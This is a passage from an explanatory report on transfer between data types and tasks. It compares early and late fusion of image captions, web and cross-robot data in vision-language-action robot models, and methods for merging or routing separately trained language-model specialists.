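where k is the pull of a caption token relative to a text token. For the harm to language, k is about 0.1 and the full effect adds 0.74 to the text loss. When half the tokens are captions, the fraction is about 0.1 and the text loss rises by 0.07. When 80% are captions, the fraction is about 0.3 and the loss rises by 0.22. A model can therefore learn from a moderate share of captions at little cost to its language, but the cost grows quickly when captions dominate. Captions also have a corresponding effect on the caption loss, which falls further when they make up more of the mixture.

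Timing matters even if the total amounts of text and captions stay the same. The exchange-rate part of the formula depends only on those totals, so it is the same for every schedule. Early fusion spreads the captions across all of training, which keeps their share of the data low at any given time and protects language performance, while late fusion concentrates them at the end, which raises their share and improves caption prediction.

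Liew and colleagues tested when to add captions to training, using about 56 billion tokens per model, a little under half of them from captions. In the early schedule, the model trained on both text and captions from the first step. In the later schedules, it trained first on text alone, then on a mixture with a larger share of captions.

| Model size | Captions as a share of the mixture | Caption loss | Text loss |
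|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 45% (early fusion) | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion | 45% (early fusion) | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 |

The model lost much of its language ability under the schedule that ended with captions alone. Developers normally keep some text in the mixture to prevent this, so the 78% schedule is the more realistic version of late fusion. Its advantage on captions fell from 0.100 in the smaller model to 0.063 in the larger one, while its disadvantage on text barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.133.

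Across a wider range of model sizes, Liew and colleagues found that the effect of concentrating the captions shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters. A model four times as large should get half the benefit from late fusion but suffer the same harm to language, so early fusion compares better as models grow. Khan's limit on shared capacity may partly explain this, because a larger network would have more room to learn captions well even when they are mixed with text. It doesn't explain why the harm to language stayed the same, since more room should have reduced that too.

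The lower caption loss also brought little practical benefit. On one test of questions about images, the larger model scored 70.6% with early fusion and 70.9% with the 78% schedule. On a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a piece of text, it scored 48.6% with early fusion and 45.7% with the 78% schedule. Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion for this reason, though their results also show that loss, the main measure in all three studies, can be a poor guide to what a model can do with images.

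Liew and colleagues also used small models. The largest had 3.5 billion parameters, and they compared schedules on the image tests only for models of up to 1 billion. The square-root rule may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. The exact exchange rates also depend on the data and how it is divided into tokens.

Every model in that study began with SigLIP 2, a vision encoder already trained on images and their descriptions, so even the early-fusion models were not trained entirely together. The study therefore compares when a language model starts learning from that encoder, and provides little evidence about whether vision needs to be trained separately. The encoder, the connector and the language model all kept changing after images were added, so the late-fusion models did not combine fixed parts.

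None of the three studies joined a trained encoder to a trained language model, left both unchanged, and compared how quickly the combined system and a jointly trained network learned a new task. The same question arises for robots trained on images and language, which must also act on what they have learned.

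## Robot control: does other data help a robot act?

Robots have much less data to learn from than language and vision models do. Web pages and photographs already exist, but someone usually has to create each robot example by steering the arms through a task. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Google's RT-1 learned from 130,000 recorded episodes, and some later models trained on tens of thousands of hours of recordings. The web holds far more text and pictures than that. Because robot data is so scarce, robot control should be where it is easiest to see whether text, pictures or the movements of other bodies can improve a robot's own movements. Critics of assembly would lose their best example if such data didn't help.

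### From images to motor commands

Most recent attempts to use other data rely on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce motor commands. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web data, then train it to imitate recordings of people operating robots. At each moment in a recording, training raises the probability that the model assigns to what the operator made the robot do next.

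The commands can be tokens, like words. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) described each step of an arm's movement with numbers for the change in the gripper's position and angle, how far to open it, and whether the task was finished. It divided the range of each movement into 256 equal intervals and gave each interval a token. If sideways movement ranged from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, each interval would be about 0.8 mm, and token 141 would mean roughly 1 cm to the right. In one version, these tokens replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary.

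Producing commands one token at a time is slow. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on Google's servers and could choose only one to three movements a second. Many newer models therefore have a smaller action part that produces a whole stretch of movement at once. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. During training, they mixed recorded movements with random numbers:

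mixture = t × recorded movement + (1 − t) × random number

Suppose the operator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, the random number is −2 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 1. The network receives this number, the images and the instruction, and has to predict the gap between the random number and the recorded movement, which is 6. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the model starts with a random number and shifts it ten times, each time by a tenth of the predicted gap. Ten shifts of 0.6 take it from −2 to 4. The real model does this for about a second of movement at once, for both arms, the grippers and the wheels.

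### One network for 604 tasks

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early test of whether one network could do many different kinds of tasks. With the same 1.2 billion parameters, it played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It reached more than half of a specialised expert's score on over 450 of 604 simulated control tasks.

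That result is about breadth. To test transfer, the researchers kept four tasks out of training, then trained smaller versions of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The versions differed only in their earlier training.

| New task | After training on everything | After training on similar tasks only | After training on images and text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Best | Second best | No benefit |
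| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best | Close second | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than similar tasks only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Training on images and text helped only with the apple task, perhaps because its pictures look fairly natural. The pole and assembly tasks did not use images at all. Boxing used images, but they look very different from the others in the training data, and the network that started from random parameters did best. These results suggest that transfer depended on whether the new task resembled what the network had been trained on.

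Sharing one network across many tasks also made Gato worse at Atari. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human score in 44 games, while Gato reached it in 23. Khan's limit on shared capacity would predict a loss like this. The researchers thought a larger model might do better.

The researchers trained Gato further on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already been trained on many examples of robots stacking red blocks on blue ones, so this was near transfer. Its further training also included simulated demonstrations of the new task, which makes the comparison less fair if the other network had none. *RoboCat* (2023) later followed Gato's training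 procedure for 240 robot tasks, and still used between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for each new real-world task.

### What web data adds

Two Google models from 2023 were better tests of whether images and text help a robot act. One of them, PaLM-E, trained on web data together with data from several robots. This joint training produced considerably better plans for a robot than training on that robot's data alone, and the gains were large when there were few robot examples. But PaLM-E only wrote the plans, and separate controllers carried them out. The controllers were not part of the joint training, so the results show transfer to planning, not to movement. There was also negative transfer. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%.

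RT-2 applied web training to the robot's movements themselves. Brohan and colleagues trained it on web images and text, along with demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen, and ran about 6,000 trials. On tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time and RT-1 about 32%. But RT-1 had only 35 million parameters, so this comparison can't separate the effect of web training from that of model size.

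The comparison of training methods is more useful. A version with 5 billion parameters that trained on robot data from scratch succeeded in 9% of these tests. Starting from a network already trained on web data raised success to 42%, and keeping web data in the mixture during robot training raised it to 44%. For the 55-billion-parameter version, keeping the web data raised success from 52% to 63%. Most of the smaller version's improvement came from starting with a web-trained network, while the larger version gained more than the smaller one from keeping the web data.

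Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language models. RT-2 could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, or choose an energy drink for someone who was tired, though no robot demonstration had covered either request. Brohan and colleagues state that RT-2 could use its existing movements in new ways, but that those movements were limited to the ones in the robot data.

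### Data from other robots

Recordings from other robots contain movements, and training on them can help a robot act. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions, trained versions of RT-1 and RT-2 on it, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data had an average success rate about 50% higher than that of the laboratory's own method.

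Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, RT-1 trained on the pooled data did no better than RT-1 trained on that laboratory's robot alone. The much larger RT-2 did benefit, so RT-1 was probably too small to absorb the extra data. In another test, Google's robot had to use skills that appeared in a different robot's data but not in its own. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time without the pooled data and 75.8% with it. Removing only the other robot's dataset from the pool lowered success to 42.8%. This is unusually direct evidence of transfer, because it identifies the data the skills came from.

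Engineers still have to make different robots' commands compatible. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) explains that most models give every robot's commands the same number of slots and fill the unused ones with zeros. A one-armed robot, for example, has zeros in the slots that another robot uses for its second arm. The paper found that filling slots with zeros works less well than a learned code for movements when data are scarce. Matching inputs and outputs served the same purpose in Ludii, where they let parameters move between board games.

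Newer work also measures how much data a new robot needs. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trained a model on two kinds of robot arm, then adapted it to a simulated humanoid it hadn't been trained on. The model succeeded 54.0% of the time with all the humanoid's data and 49.5% with a fifth of it. The best rival reached 48.8% with all the data. Earlier training should ideally give roughly this saving when a robot learns a new task, but the rival differed in more than its earlier training.

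A general vision-language model, by contrast, can be a poor starting point. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model built from one succeeded in 13.33% of tests, while a model first trained on 100 robot tasks succeeded in 39.72%. Some improvement was expected because the second model had more practice controlling robots, but the gap suggests that knowledge from the web is a weak substitute for that practice.

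### Removing one source at a time

Black and colleagues tested several sources of data in one model, π0.5, which they wanted to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. They had about 400 hours of recordings from about 100 homes of the kind of robot it would control, which has two arms on a wheeled base. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including fixed arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and the web. The model also learned to predict short written steps, such as "pick up the plate", before acting.

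They then trained versions without some of the data sources and tested each in mock homes. The four tasks were putting dishes in a sink, putting items in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed, with ten trials per task. Removing the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made performance significantly worse, and removing both lowered it further. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to average performance.

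With only 40 trials per version, a modest benefit from web data could have gone unnoticed. A benefit did appear in a second test, where the robot had to pick a named object from among five, including some that were missing from its robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Without web data, it did significantly worse on these unfamiliar objects. Data from other robots helped with both familiar and unfamiliar objects. So web data mostly helped π0.5 work out which object people meant, while other robots' data also helped it handle objects.

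Black and colleagues also compared the full model with one that had trained in the test homes, and the two did about equally well. Without the other data sources, the model did significantly worse even if it had trained in the test homes, so experience in those homes was not enough to replace what it learned from other robots and tasks. This counts against training the arm controller separately on its own data and leaving the rest to an orchestrator.

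### When human video begins to help

People are easier to record than robots, but they have hands instead of grippers. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) filmed people doing four tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and turned them into a path like a robot gripper's. The researchers then trained π0.5 on equal shares of human data and the most similar robot data, treating people as one more type of robot.

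Each task included something that appeared only in the human recordings, which lasted three hours for most tasks and five for the eggs.

| What only people had demonstrated | Score with robot data alone | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
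| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The score of 57% for eggs is close to chance, because a robot that puts eggs in cartons at random gets about half of them right. Each experiment had between 20 and 40 trials. With 20 trials in each condition, the dresser's improvement from 25% to 50% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it could be partly luck, though luck is less likely to explain all four improvements.

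Kareer and colleagues also varied the model's earlier robot training. The human data did not help when they started from a vision-language model with no robot training, or with training on a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. For the dresser, it did not help even at half the variety, and may have done some harm. It clearly helped at three quarters or more, and helped more when the earlier training included other types of robot.

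Sorting eggs shows most clearly why this matters. More varied robot training barely improved the score on its own, since no robot had sorted eggs by colour, but it made the human demonstrations much more useful. An experiment that measured only immediate performance would have missed this benefit, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned that their own tests could miss benefits of this kind. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' mathematics, transfer also depends on the diversity of earlier tasks, although the mathematics does not predict where the benefit should begin.

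The model's internal activity may explain this result. Plotted in two dimensions, the activity for human and robot recordings of the same task formed separate clusters when the model had little robot training. The clusters overlapped after more varied training, which suggests a shared representation. Such plots can mislead because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are weaker evidence than the success rates.

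The robots could already pick up eggs and spice bottles, so the human recordings mostly taught them what to do with familiar movements. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier methods, which it says transfer goals, shapes and progress but do not model how an action changes the object. Language can help relate human movements to robot movements. *EXE* (2026) used descriptions of actions to match movements that follow different paths but do the same thing. Its average success rate on simulated tasks was 74.1% with this method, and 76.2% when the final training also used the features shared by people and robots.

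### New movements in 2026

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported stronger evidence that movements can transfer. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested whether their model could fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. They had recorded laundry folding only on smaller, lighter arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who knew how to fold shirts with the small arms but had never tried with the large ones, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 trials. That sample is small, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the model was clearly not far behind the operators.

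Operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 approached from directly above with the large arms, which suited their size and position. This is still transfer between robots that do the same task, and π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the large arms. But the large arms needed a different movement, and the model found one without a demonstration.

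Pictures from a separately trained image generator significantly improved the folding. Every few seconds, the generator drew what the cameras should see after the next step, and π0.7 used the picture as a goal. The generator began as a general image model and was then trained on video, human recordings and some of the robot data. Web training may therefore help a robot work out how to grip something if the controller receives a picture of the right grip, although the improvement could also come from the generator's robot data.

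Ai and colleagues tested the value of variety with a better control than most of the earlier studies had. They trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Although both had the same amount of data, the first did much worse on short tasks that neither had practised. Data quality also mattered. Adding slower and clumsier recordings of folding could lower performance, but the model kept improving if it also received labels for each recording's speed and quality. The labels serve a similar purpose to the ranking of datasets in Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem.

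It is hard to say how new the unfamiliar tasks were. The robot could partly load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though nobody had deliberately recorded that task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a long search turned up two recordings of robots closing air fryers and some related data from another project. The robot often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

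Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, also transferred skills between quite different robots, including a humanoid. Google credited a method called Motion Transfer, but *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that the Gemini Robotics 1.5 paper does not describe how the method works, so other researchers can't easily tell how much of the result comes from the method and how much from the data.

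In August 2026, the company Generalist introduced GEN-1.5, which had learned from a huge collection of data on people handling objects. According to a Chinese press report, 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat and swept with it. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Catching a spider with a glass and a postcard would take the same sort of improvisation.

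GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, which seems right, since 12 seconds is too short to teach an arm to grasp. Most commercial robots still need more than one short demonstration. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence invited companies to upload their own data and train its models further for each application, though it says this takes much less data than before (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

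### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many current robots still divide the work between a planner that decides what to do next and a controller that moves the arms, partly because a controller may have to send 50 commands a second, while a large model can take a good part of a second to produce one answer. This division looks like evidence for combining narrow systems, and in SayCan it largely was, because the skills gained nothing from the language model's training. Newer designs vary a good deal.

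| Robot model | What plans | What the controller receives | Did they train together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | A vision-language model | A list of numbers | Yes |
| π0.5 | The same network that acts | A short written step | Yes |
| π0.7 | A second model of the same design, and an image generator | A written step and pictures | No, but their data overlapped |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | A separate reasoning model | A written step | No, but both came from Gemini |

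Helix, which the company Figure introduced in 2025 for its humanoid robots, has a planner and a controller, but it is not an assembly because the two trained together on robot recordings. Training used the controller's errors to adjust both parts. The planner has 7 billion parameters and updates seven to nine times a second, while the controller has 80 million and sends 200 commands a second. The planner had already learned from web data before this joint training, so Helix is closest to late fusion.

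Gemini Robotics 1.5 is closer to a combination of systems, since its planner and controller communicate through written instructions and can work separately. But neither is narrow, because both started from a model with very broad training, and the controller also trained on data from several robots and the web.

π0.7 contains a partial barrier even within its main model. The action part can read everything the vision-language part computes, but its errors do not change that part. The vision-language part instead learns about movement by predicting coded versions of the same commands. Ai and colleagues use this arrangement because it makes training more stable. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) goes further and trains the action part alone on the motions of several robots before connecting it to a vision-language model. In 13 tasks, the combined model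 then learned faster and succeeded more often, especially where real robot data were scarce. Some separate training can therefore be useful, provided the parts later train together.

Black and colleagues tested a planner that knew little about the controller by replacing π0.5's planner with GPT-4 and keeping its controller. GPT-4 received a description of the task and a list of common steps to choose from. This version did worst of all those they tried. Even a human expert who chose the steps did slightly worse than π0.5's own planner. GPT-4 was an old model by then and had no robot training, but the human expert understood how to tidy a kitchen, so a planner apparently also needs to know which instructions its controller will carry out well.

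The second-best version learned to predict written steps during training, but when controlling the robot it went straight from the request to the movements. A version that never learned to predict the steps did significantly worse. Much of the value of planning therefore came from learning about plans and movements in the same network, rather than from passing messages between a planning step and a movement step.

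Kareer and colleagues found that the robot performed better when both its planner and its controller had trained on the human recordings than when only one had. When only the planner had trained on them, the controller misinterpreted its instructions. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it sometimes selected one that was already on the rack. When only the controller had trained on them, the planner kept instructing it to pick up a bottle that the robot had already picked up. If the two had been separate narrow systems, engineers would have had to notice that both needed the recordings and train each one on them.

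Other results for π0.7 are more encouraging for combining systems. When Ai and colleagues gave the robot spoken instructions one step at a time, it got much further with the air fryer than it had with a single request. They then used recordings of these instructions to train a planner, which did about as well as the human coach on five unfamiliar tasks. This took no new recordings of movement, because the planner put the controller's existing skills in a useful order. However, the controller was not narrow, since it had learned those skills from many robots and tasks and could follow instructions such as "open the air fryer" for an appliance it had barely encountered.

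## Fusing separately trained specialists into one network

The robot studies often changed several things at once, such as the data, the size of the model and the way its parts communicate. Language models allow a cleaner test of combining specialists. Engineers can copy one model several times, train each copy separately on a different domain, and then combine the copies. They can also train another copy on all the same data and compare its performance with that of the combined model.

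### Three ways to combine specialists

The simplest method is to average the specialists' parameters, or weights. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 after training on code and 0.46 after training on science. The average is 0.51. In the notation of *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026), this is a special case of a more general sum:

combined = start + α × (change from code) + β × (change from science)

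Averaging sets α and β to ½. Task arithmetic sets both to 1, which keeps each change in full and gives 0.52. Both methods produce a single network the size of the original. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) notes that the reasons such merging works are still poorly understood.

Routing leaves the specialists as they are and adds a router, a small network that decides how much each one contributes. In the simplest version, every specialist reads the text and predicts the next token, and the router gives each specialist a score. A formula turns the scores into weights:

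weight = e^(this specialist's score) / sum of e^(score) over all specialists

If the router scores the code specialist 8 and the science and fiction specialists 0, the code specialist gets 99.9% of the weight. The system then combines the three specialists' predictions in proportion to their weights. The router has to learn its scores from text sampled from all three domains.

In the third method, engineers freeze the starting model and train a small add-on for each skill, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module. A typical matrix in a language model has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million values. A LoRA module represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, for example 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, which together have only about 262,000 values. Engineers can then multiply the changes from two modules by chosen weights and add them to the same frozen model.

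### Code, science and fiction

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested routing and averaging on Pythia, a small language model with 410 million parameters, taken from an early point in its training. Kumaresan trained three copies for 2,000 steps each, one on computer code, one on science questions and one on novels, and then trained a router on mixed data for 500 steps. For comparison, Kumaresan trained another copy on all three domains for 6,000 steps. The table gives each model's loss on new text, where lower is better.

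| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| Specialists averaged | 2.014 | 2.732 | 2.711 | 2.486 |
| Specialists with a router | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |
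| One model trained on everything | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |

The routed model's average loss was 7.7% lower than that of the fiction specialist, the best of the three specialists overall. A model made by averaging the weights was 3.4% worse than the fiction specialist.

The 7.7% gain comes from covering more domains. The fiction specialist had no extra training in code or science, so any system that included the other two specialists and used them sensibly would beat it. In each domain, the router sent over 99.9% of the weight to the matching specialist, and the fused model's loss was the same as that specialist's. Kumaresan also calculated the result of assigning each domain to its own specialist, and it matched to five decimal places. The fused model therefore works like the three AlphaZero players with a switch between them. It does better than the capability envelope of Imas and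 colleagues, which limits a team to the average of its members' skills, but it only matches its best member in each domain.

The jointly trained model did almost as well on average. Its loss was 4.5% higher than the specialists' on code and 3.2% higher on science, but 6.1% lower on fiction. A third of its training was on fiction, about as much as the fiction specialist had, so the code and science data seem to have helped. Kumaresan's explanation is that mixed training stopped the model from fitting its fiction data too closely. If so, this is a rather modest kind of positive transfer, since almost any other data might have had the same effect. The routed system cannot benefit in this way because its fiction specialist trained only on fiction.

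A larger version of Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a loss 10.9% below the best specialist's after training on all the data. It is reasonable to compare this model with the fused one, because the fused model contains three networks and takes nearly three times as long to run as one. But the larger model used more computing and probably had a better starting point.

The fused model's advantage over the best single specialist grows almost automatically as specialists are added, because no single specialist can be good at everything. On a test of five domains, the advantage was 1.8% with two specialists and 13.0% with five. The advantage also depends on the router. When Kumaresan fused specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, the router in one of three runs sent nearly all the Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and the fused model was hardly better at Yoruba than the original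 model.

This is a small study by one author. Its main result was first reported as a 14.2% gain, then corrected after a code review found that the fused model and its rivals had been tested on different samples of text. The gain also shrank to 0.4% when the specialists started from a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters. Lower loss did not reliably produce better answers either. A fused model built from an early version of the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6% on five standard tests, compared with 50.6% for that early version alone.

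### Larger models and longer training

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, a 2024 study from Meta, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues combined specialists more closely. They trained separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2 on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. They kept every specialist's feedforward parts, averaged everything else, and put a router in each layer to choose two feedforward parts for each token. They then trained the combined network jointly on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

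The fused model averaged 47.9% across a range of tests, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary network trained on the same data. But the fused model was also larger. A better comparison is with a network of the same design that started with four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward parts instead of separately trained ones. That network averaged 46.3% when trained on the same data and 47.3% when trained with about the same amount of computing. Most of the advantage therefore came from having a larger network with a router, and fairly little from training the specialists separately.

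In a shorter test, freezing the specialists' feedforward parts during the final training made almost no difference to the average score. This stage seems mostly to have trained the routers and repaired the averaged parts, without the specialists learning much from one another. There was a sign of transfer earlier, within a single specialist, when training Llama-2 on mathematics raised its score on a programming test from 12.8% to 25.0%. The mathematics data included some mathematical code, so part of this gain may have come from direct practice with code. Training Llama-2 on code instead lowered its score on school mathematics from 14.7% to 12.0%.

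*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, presents a method for organisations that cannot share their data. Each specialist trains alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. Because all the specialists learn to work with that model, they also work together more easily. Without this step, the fused model's average score fell from 46.7% to 38.8%.

A successor, BAR, extends the approach to the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and, through trial and reward, to solve problems. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) used BAR to add mathematics, code, tool use and safety to an existing model. The table compares the three systems on the two skills they share. Each figure is the average percentage across two to four tests.

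| System | Skill | Specialist | Fused | Jointly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | Mathematics | 29.2 | 27.4 | 28.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Code | 36.0 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| FlexOlmo | Mathematics | 50.4 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| FlexOlmo | Code | 22.4 | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| BAR | Mathematics | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| BAR | Code | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |

None of the fused models beat its specialist by more than half a point. Two of the jointly trained models beat the code specialist by 5 and 9 points, as critics of assembly would expect if other data helps a model learn to program. The comparisons are inexact because FlexOlmo's jointly trained comparison model used twice as much computing, and BAR's repeated a large part of the original model's training with new data.

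FlexOlmo beat all its parts on six sets of general tests. On questions from college admission and similar exams, for example, it scored 45.8%, while its best part scored 40.7%. Shi and colleagues see this as synergy between the specialists. The gain could also come from switching between specialists within a test set, because such exams mix mathematics questions with questions about reading and law. A system that sends each question to the right specialist can get a higher total than any of them, even if no question needs more than one specialist.

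BAR's most useful feature for engineers is that they can replace one specialist without disturbing the others. When Morrison and colleagues put in a better code specialist, the code score rose 16.5 points and the mathematics score fell 0.4. A better mathematics specialist raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and the code score by 0.3. Keeping the specialists independent protects each skill from harm when another specialist is replaced, but it also prevents that skill from benefiting when another improves.

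### Problems that need two skills at once

Tests of one domain at a time cannot show whether fused specialists can combine knowledge from different domains. Kumaresan gave the fused Pythia model a few requests that mixed domains, including one to derive an equation for protein folding using Python. The router gave 96% of the weight to the science specialist at the word "protein" and nearly all of it to the code specialist at "pandas", a Python tool. It gave "folding" to the fiction specialist. Kumaresan published these weights but no scores for the answers, so the results show only that the router can switch specialists mid-sentence.

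In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on word problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as one about five pies cut into 425,558 pieces each. The model had to answer by writing a short program, so it needed to work out the right calculation and write code that worked. The researchers added together two LoRA modules, one trained on mathematics and the other on general programming. They set the weights for each module using a small sample of the two training datasets and none of the test problems.

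| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.9% |
| With the code module | 8.0% |
| With the mathematics module | 14.2% |
| With one module trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| With the two modules added together | 21.1% |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model solved problems that neither module could solve alone. The code module added 2.1 points to the original model's score and the mathematics module added 8.3, so between them they should have solved at most 16.3% of the problems. That leaves about 5% that only the combination could solve.

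This assumes that neither module made the model forget how to solve any problem it could solve before, but specialists often do forget things. If these two did, they might between them have solved as many as 22.2% of the problems, and the argument would fail. A list of the problems each one solved would have shown whether this happened. The merged model probably still combined the two skills to some extent, because every solution needed both a correct calculation and a working program, and it produced many more solutions than either module did.

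It also beat joint training on the two datasets. One reason is that the jointly trained module sometimes failed to answer in code, while merged models answered in code more than 99% of the time. The advantage may not extend to larger combinations. In a simpler experiment with three modules, each trained on a different layout of the same question, joint training beat every merging method. In *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025) also report diminishing returns as the number of specialists grows, although their method reduces the problem for up to 20 specialists.

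According to *Model Merging* (2026), merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model can produce one that codes in Japanese. This combination suits merging well because one specialist contributes mostly the language and the other mostly the content.

A harder test is to combine two facts, each learned by a different module. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) trained one module on who was married to whom and another on where people lived, then asked where somebody's spouse lived. If Zint is married to Frosk and Frosk lives in London, the answer is London. Across six models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the combined modules answered 1% to 9% of these questions correctly when the names were familiar but the relationships were made up.

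Chen and colleagues explain this mathematically, with a proof for a much simplified one-layer network. A module that stores a fact changes the network's response to one form of question. A question about where Zint's spouse lives partly matches what each module learned, so both respond at once and the network blends their answers instead of using the first to look up the second.

Scores rose to between 74% and 95% when both modules had also trained on worked examples that went through the two steps in order, even though the examples were about invented people and places and didn't reveal any of the answers. Scores still reached between 43% and 92% when the examples covered other two-step questions, such as where a person's spouse studied. When only one module had trained on worked examples, scores stayed between 9% and 35%. The modules could therefore combine facts they had learned separately,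 but only after both had trained on examples of combining facts.

An ordinary cascade could avoid this difficulty. An orchestrator could query the first module for Zint's spouse, then use the answer, "Frosk", to query the other module for where Frosk lives. Merging the modules into one network removes the interface between them but also the order in which they run, which the network has to relearn.

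Chen and colleagues also tried school mathematics. They trained one module on standard word problems and another on problems with an extra condition, then tested the combination on problems with two extra conditions. In a small general model, averaging the modules raised the score from 5% to 10%. In two models that already specialised in mathematics, it lowered the scores from 47% to 24% and from 68% to 34%. They had trained the modules on solutions written in ordinary language, which may have suppressed the specialised models' tendency to calculate with code. Chen and colleagues think skills were easier to combine on the problems in *LoRA Soups* because those problems changed only the size of the numbers and kept the familiar form of the questions.

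Joint training doesn't guarantee new abilities either. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared specialists, merged models and a jointly trained model on 168 tasks for software agents. It found no significant differences among them, and the joint model did not beat the best specialist for each task. With so few tasks, though, the comparison could easily miss a difference of several percentage points.

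### Why specialists need a common start

Averaging works only if each parameter has roughly the same role in every specialist. Two networks that start from different random values can learn the same features in different places. If the 50th unit in some layer responds to brackets in one network and to dates in the other, averaging their weights produces a unit that responds well to neither. Copies of a trained model start with every feature in the same place, and a moderate amount of further training leaves most features there.

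Longer training can undo this. When Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists that had been through a long stage of training on domain text, the merged model scored 6.5% overall, far below the 31.3% of the model the specialists started from. Without that stage, averaging gave 36.9%. Even a different random seed can reduce general accuracy. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), adding a specialist's changes to a model trained with another seed kept 77% of the improvement in the target skills but lowered general accuracy by 1.7 points, which the study counted as a failure.

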